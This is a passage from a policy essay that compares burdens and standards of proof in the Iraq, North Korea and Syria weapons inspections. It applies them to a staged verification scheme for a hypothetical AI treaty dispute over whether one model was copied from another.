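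On the same day, the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003) quoted the president's spokesman as saying the "bottom line" of Blix's report was that the world had "no confidence" that Saddam Hussein had disarmed. That fairly described what the inspectors could not verify, but it did not establish that Iraq had weapons. American intelligence agencies nevertheless believed Iraq probably had stockpiles of up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons.

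Powell had argued that Iraq was cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. According to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the war, Blix also told the Council that this activity could be interpreted differently. Iraq said that it was innocent and that the inspectors' results proved it. In a reply carried by ReliefWeb, it argued that nobody could conceal the production of such weapons. This was an overstatement, since Iraq itself had concealed a biological programme for years.

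By 7 March, Blix was reporting faster co-operation from Iraq, which had accepted that it must destroy its Al-Samoud 2 missiles, according to the UN (2003). The United States and Britain invaded two weeks later.

The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, then looked for the weapons and found a few old, abandoned chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile on its own in 1991. It also concluded that Saddam meant to resume making chemical weapons once sanctions ended. Charles Duelfer, who led the group, could not answer every question about retained stocks, but told the Senate he believed there were none, RFE/RL reports.

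### How much the gaps proved

Missing records were weak evidence that Iraq still had weapons, because it would have lacked them whether it had hidden its weapons or secretly destroyed them. If a government with hidden weapons would fail to produce convincing records 95 percent of the time, and one that had secretly destroyed its weapons would fail 85 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. These figures are invented, but the second is unlikely to be low because secret destruction is meant to leave little evidence.

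Iraq also had a reason to look guilty when it was not, because Saddam, the Survey Group found, wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical weapons. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* says UN inspections helped persuade him to get rid of the evidence of his weapons. If so, the pressure to disarm also contributed to the loss of evidence that could have shown he had disarmed.

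The inspectors' fruitless searches should have counted for more than they did. If someone began the winter 80 percent sure that Iraq had stocks of weapons of mass destruction (odds of 4 to 1), and the inspectors had an even chance of finding real stocks by February, then finding none would cut the odds to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If the inspectors had an 80 percent chance of finding them, the odds would fall to 0.8 to 1, or 44 percent. This higher chance of detection became more plausible as inspectors followed up tips. Blix told the BBC that June that they had found something at only three of the sites intelligence agencies had suggested, and no weapons of mass destruction at any of them.

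The rule that Iraq had to account for its weapons was reasonable for a state that had made and used them, though critics of the war sometimes blame it. The Council was also right that Iraq had not disclosed everything. The mistake was to treat incomplete disclosure as proof of hidden stocks, and then to act on it with an irreversible invasion.

State A would be tempted to make the same mistake if the company in B had deleted N's training logs.

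### North Korea's plutonium

Ten years earlier, when Blix ran the IAEA, inspectors in North Korea had found stronger evidence than a gap. North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992, and the country declared its nuclear material in May. The declaration included a small amount of plutonium from a plant at Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory. North Korea said it had separated this plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single campaign in 1990.

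Spent fuel contains a mixture of plutonium isotopes that depends largely on how long the fuel was in the reactor. When a plant dissolves the fuel and extracts the plutonium, a little remains in the liquid waste. The extracted plutonium and the plutonium left in the waste should therefore have the same mixture of isotopes.

According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium and the waste were inconsistent with each other and with North Korea's account of the fuel. In another account, the IAEA explains that the waste indicated some plutonium North Korea had not declared, and the declared plutonium indicated some waste it had not shown. The inspectors could also estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium, because one isotope, plutonium-241, slowly decays into americium. The americium indicated several separation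 campaigns rather than one.

The mismatch between North Korea's plutonium and its waste was much stronger evidence than Iraq's missing bombs because it contradicted North Korea's declaration. An honest government might lose a record, but if its declaration was true, the plutonium and the waste should have matched. However, the IAEA could not tell from the samples whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

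Inspectors might have been able to answer that question by examining more waste. According to an IAEA history on a UN website, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two structures of a kind used to store nuclear waste, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage. Inspectors had briefly visited one in September 1992 and seen a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that it also had an underground level.

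North Korea refused a proper inspection. It said the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear work, and it objected to the IAEA's use of another country's intelligence. The IAEA replied that military sites were not exempt and that its doubts had begun with its own samples. The second point is a good answer to the usual complaint about hostile intelligence, because inspectors used the satellite images to decide where to look, but their reason for looking came from material North Korea itself had presented.

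On 9 February 1993 Blix requested a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections. Article 73 of the agreement allowed this if the information from North Korea was "not adequate" for the IAEA to do its job. The IAEA did not have to show that North Korea had probably broken the agreement, let alone that it was building a bomb.

North Korea still refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance, and found separately that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The non-compliance finding rested on the refusal of access, so the Board did not need to decide how much plutonium North Korea had hidden or what it meant to do with it.

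That finding was right, because North Korea had plainly refused access that its agreement required. Its declaration was almost certainly incomplete too, but the quantity of missing plutonium remained unknown. Blix warned in a letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the way North Korea was unloading fuel from its reactor in May 1994 would soon make it impossible to reconstruct the reactor's history. Eight years later the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

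North Korea's 2006 nuclear test shows that the worry was justified. It doesn't show that the amount of plutonium hidden in 1992 was large, because by 2006 North Korea had separated much more from the fuel it unloaded in 1994.

### Syria and "reasonable grounds to believe"

In Syria, investigators had to prove who had used chemical weapons, and Syria did not have to prove its innocence. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, has a Fact-Finding Mission that determines whether anyone used a chemical weapon. Since 2019, its Investigation and Identification Team has tried to establish who did. The team cannot rule that a state violated the Convention or that a person committed a crime, because member states decide the first question and courts decide the second.

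The team's standard is "reasonable grounds to believe", which its first report (OPCW, 2020) defines as enough reliable information for "an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe" that somebody was involved. The report compares this to "reasonable suspicion" and to the International Criminal Court's standard for issuing an arrest warrant. No criminal court could convict anyone on that basis, and the ICJ, as in the Myanmar case, would treat such a finding with some caution.

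The report attributes three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017 to the Syrian air force. On 30 March, at about 6 a.m., an aircraft dropped a sarin bomb on the southern edge of the town, affecting at least 60 people. Flight data and spotters' reports indicated that a Syrian Su-22 had taken off from Shayrat airbase shortly before. The bomb fragments appeared to come from an M4000, a chemical bomb that only Syria had made.

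Syria would not let the team visit the site, so the team relied on fragments that other people had collected. This made the chain of custody, the record of who held each piece of evidence and when, a serious problem. The team interviewed the collectors and checked where and when they had filmed the site. It was fairly strict about custody. It used one fragment that reached the OPCW almost eleven months after a sarin attack on 24 March, because videos, documents and witnesses covered the whole period. It excluded another fragment from the same crater because it could not confirm where that fragment came from or fully establish who had held it.

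The best evidence for the attack on 30 March was inside metal parts of the bomb. Two filling plugs, still closed and difficult for experts to open, contained traces of the chemicals left by Syrian-type sarin. A part from the bomb's mixing system also contained what looked like lubricating grease. Planting sarin inside intact plugs would have been much harder than splashing it on scrap metal.

The OPCW also had samples from Syria's declared stockpile of a sarin ingredient called DF. A laboratory made sarin from two of these samples and from its own DF, and the results from the Syrian material strongly matched the chemicals found at Ltamenah. This resembles a lineage test, with the stockpile as the reference and the laboratory's DF as a control. One control would be very few for a test of AI models. The chemists also compared samples from other sarin attacks, but their full analysis is in a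 classified annex that only the Convention's member states can read.

The team considered whether an armed group might have stolen Syrian sarin, but Syria insisted that it had always controlled its stockpile, and the team found no sign of a theft. It also considered whether a group might have collected contaminated scraps from an old test range, but learned that Syria had tested the M4000 there with mustard agent, not sarin. The team called its conclusions the only plausible explanation of the evidence. That is more than "reasonable grounds" requires, and it closely resembles the ICJ's test for inferring intent.

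The OPCW report states that, in reaching its findings, the team drew no inference from Syria's refusal to co-operate. This made the findings easier to defend than those on Iraq, because nobody could say that the team had found against Syria merely for failing to prove its innocence.

However, findings that meet the same standard can rest on evidence of very different strength. The team also found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on Ltamenah's hospital on 25 March. It never obtained the cylinder, and the samples could not show where the chlorine came from because chlorine is a common industrial chemical. The witnesses, videos and flight reports may well justify the finding, but the standard alone does not show that the evidence in the sarin cases was stronger.

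### The objections of Syria and Russia

Syria (2023) refused to recognise the team, said it had no legal foundation, and called its reports politicised. Russia makes a similar legal argument. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* quotes Russia's representative as saying that identifying those responsible "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention".

The Convention does not mention such a team. But it lets the member states' Conference oversee how the treaty works and review compliance, and its rules on investigating alleged use call for information that might help identify where a weapon came from. The OPCW's position therefore seems stronger. Drafters of an AI treaty could avoid the dispute by writing the investigators' power to name a state into the text.

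Russia's objections to the evidence are more useful. In a 2021 Security Council meeting, according to the UN's summary, a speaker who appears to have been Russia's representative accused the team of disregarding the chain of custody. That overstates the problem, since the team rejected a fragment over its chain of custody. But the investigators could not collect the evidence themselves, and they relied heavily on experts and laboratories they did not name. Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma criticised the ICJ for consulting unnamed experts, and a state accused of using sarin has at least as good a reason to want to question such experts.

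After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the team had a chance to test its approach. Syria's new authorities let the investigators in and gave them documents, the first time Syria had co-operated. In January 2026 the OPCW (2026) blamed the old government for another attack, in which a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder near Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people.

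The documents supported the finding that an army unit called the Tiger Forces controlled some of the helicopters. The new authorities had fought Assad and might want his government blamed, so their documents need checking too. But the team had strong evidence of its own against staging. The cylinder sat in a metal cradle with three fins, a design that nobody had recorded before but that later became the usual one for Syrian chlorine bombs. Someone trying to frame the government would probably have copied an older design, and could hardly have predicted the one that later became common.

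The Russian Mission to the UN answers that Syria's new co-operation does not make the team legitimate. This is legally correct, because a change of government in Damascus does not alter the Convention. But this legal point does not affect whether the reports' factual claims are true.

| | Iraq, 2002–2003 | North Korea, 1992–1993 | Syria, since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to show what | Iraq, that it had declared and destroyed everything | North Korea, that its declaration was correct and complete | Investigators, that a particular party carried out an attack |
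| Standard | "Full" disclosure, with no set level of proof | Information "adequate" for the IAEA to verify the declaration | Reasonable grounds to believe |
| Main evidence | Gaps in records | Samples that contradicted the declaration | Fragments, chemistry, flight data and witnesses |
| Effect of not co-operating | A breach, and for some governments a sign of hidden weapons | A breach in itself | No inference about who carried out the attack |
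| Was the conclusion right? | Yes about disclosure, no about stocks | Yes about access; the amount of plutonium is unknown | Probably, though less certain for chlorine than for sarin |

### Standards that rise with the consequences

The IAEA and the OPCW both use a lower standard for investigating a state than for condemning it. The IAEA could ask for a special inspection of North Korea because the information it had was inadequate. The OPCW's finding of "reasonable grounds" in Syria went to its member states, which gave Syria 90 days to correct its declarations and suspended its voting rights only in April 2021. The response to Iraq's failure to account for its weapons escalated to an invasion without a matching increase in the evidence.

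A treaty on AI models could set out such stages explicitly. A specific inconsistency might be enough for inspectors to ask questions. An inspection would require stronger evidence, and a finding of breach would require stronger evidence still, in line with the cost-of-error formula.

Voting rules can raise or lower a threshold as much as the wording of a standard can. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, requires at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council to approve an inspection. B would need 31 votes to block a visit to the company under the first rule, while A would need 30 votes to get one under the second.

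The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its Executive Council consider charging a state for an inspection if the state abused its right to request one. An AI treaty could discourage abuse in the same way, and also by limiting each state to a few requests a year.

Published proposals for AI agreements tend to be more specific about how to detect a violation than about the standard of proof. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs or data centres. It groups them into methods that need little or no access to the suspected country, such as remote sensing; methods that need its permission, such as inspections; and methods that depend on rules about hardware. This grouping fits a staged system well, because the first group could supply the evidence needed to justify an inspection. But the paper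 covers the size and location of training, not whether one model derives from another.

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) would put much of the burden of explanation on the developer. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on. Inspectors could retrieve a snapshot later, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced it. As in Iraq, the inspected side would have to account for something, but the developer would know in advance which records to keep. Inspectors would also start from a snapshot they knew existed, whereas a suspected bomb might not exist.

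### State A's complaint in stages

Suppose the treaty sets thresholds of 5 percent for formal questions, 20 percent for an inspection and 90 percent for a finding that one model derives from another. An inspectorate need not publish such numbers, but they make the example easier to follow. Suppose also that the inspectorate initially puts the probability that N derives from M at 2 percent, and that each piece of evidence is independent of the others. All the figures below are invented.

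| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's logs show suspicious queries from accounts linked to the company | 5 | 9% | Questions to B |
| A neutral laboratory finds a match between N's and M's answers | 10 | 51% | An inspection |
| Inspectors find M's planted errors in N's training data | 50 | 98% | A finding of derivation |
| Or: inspectors search the data and find nothing | 0.1 | 9% | More questions, but no second inspection |

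At the first stage, the inspectorate asks B who controlled the accounts and what the company did with the answers. B should get a fixed time to reply, and the questions should be narrow enough for an honest company to answer. The inspectorate can fairly ask "Which data did you add to N after March?", but "Prove that you never used M" repeats the demand that Iraq could not meet.

If B gives a poor answer, the inspectorate can order the laboratory test, but it should give that answer less weight than a contradiction. An answer such as "We no longer have that file" resembles Iraq's missing records. If B says the company stopped using M in January but the logs show a thousand queries in April, the contradiction is closer to North Korea's mismatched plutonium.

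The last row of the table matters because of Iraq. An inspection is a test only if it can lower suspicion as well as raise it. If the inspectors had a good chance of finding M's answers and found none, they should become less suspicious, and A should have to present new evidence before they return.

A refusal is harder to handle because a finding based on it would depend on a guess about how often innocent states refuse, and a similar guess went badly wrong in Iraq. With the earlier figures for a protected inspection, B's refusal would raise the inspectorate's belief from 51 to 91 percent, just enough for a finding of derivation, although nobody has looked at N's training data.

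Treating the refusal as a separate breach, as the IAEA did with North Korea, is safer, but B might then refuse because the penalty for refusing was lighter than the penalty for copying M. The treaty could reduce that temptation by letting other members keep N out of their markets until B admits the inspectors. This would be expensive for B, but if N was not copied from M, B could end the exclusion within weeks by admitting them.
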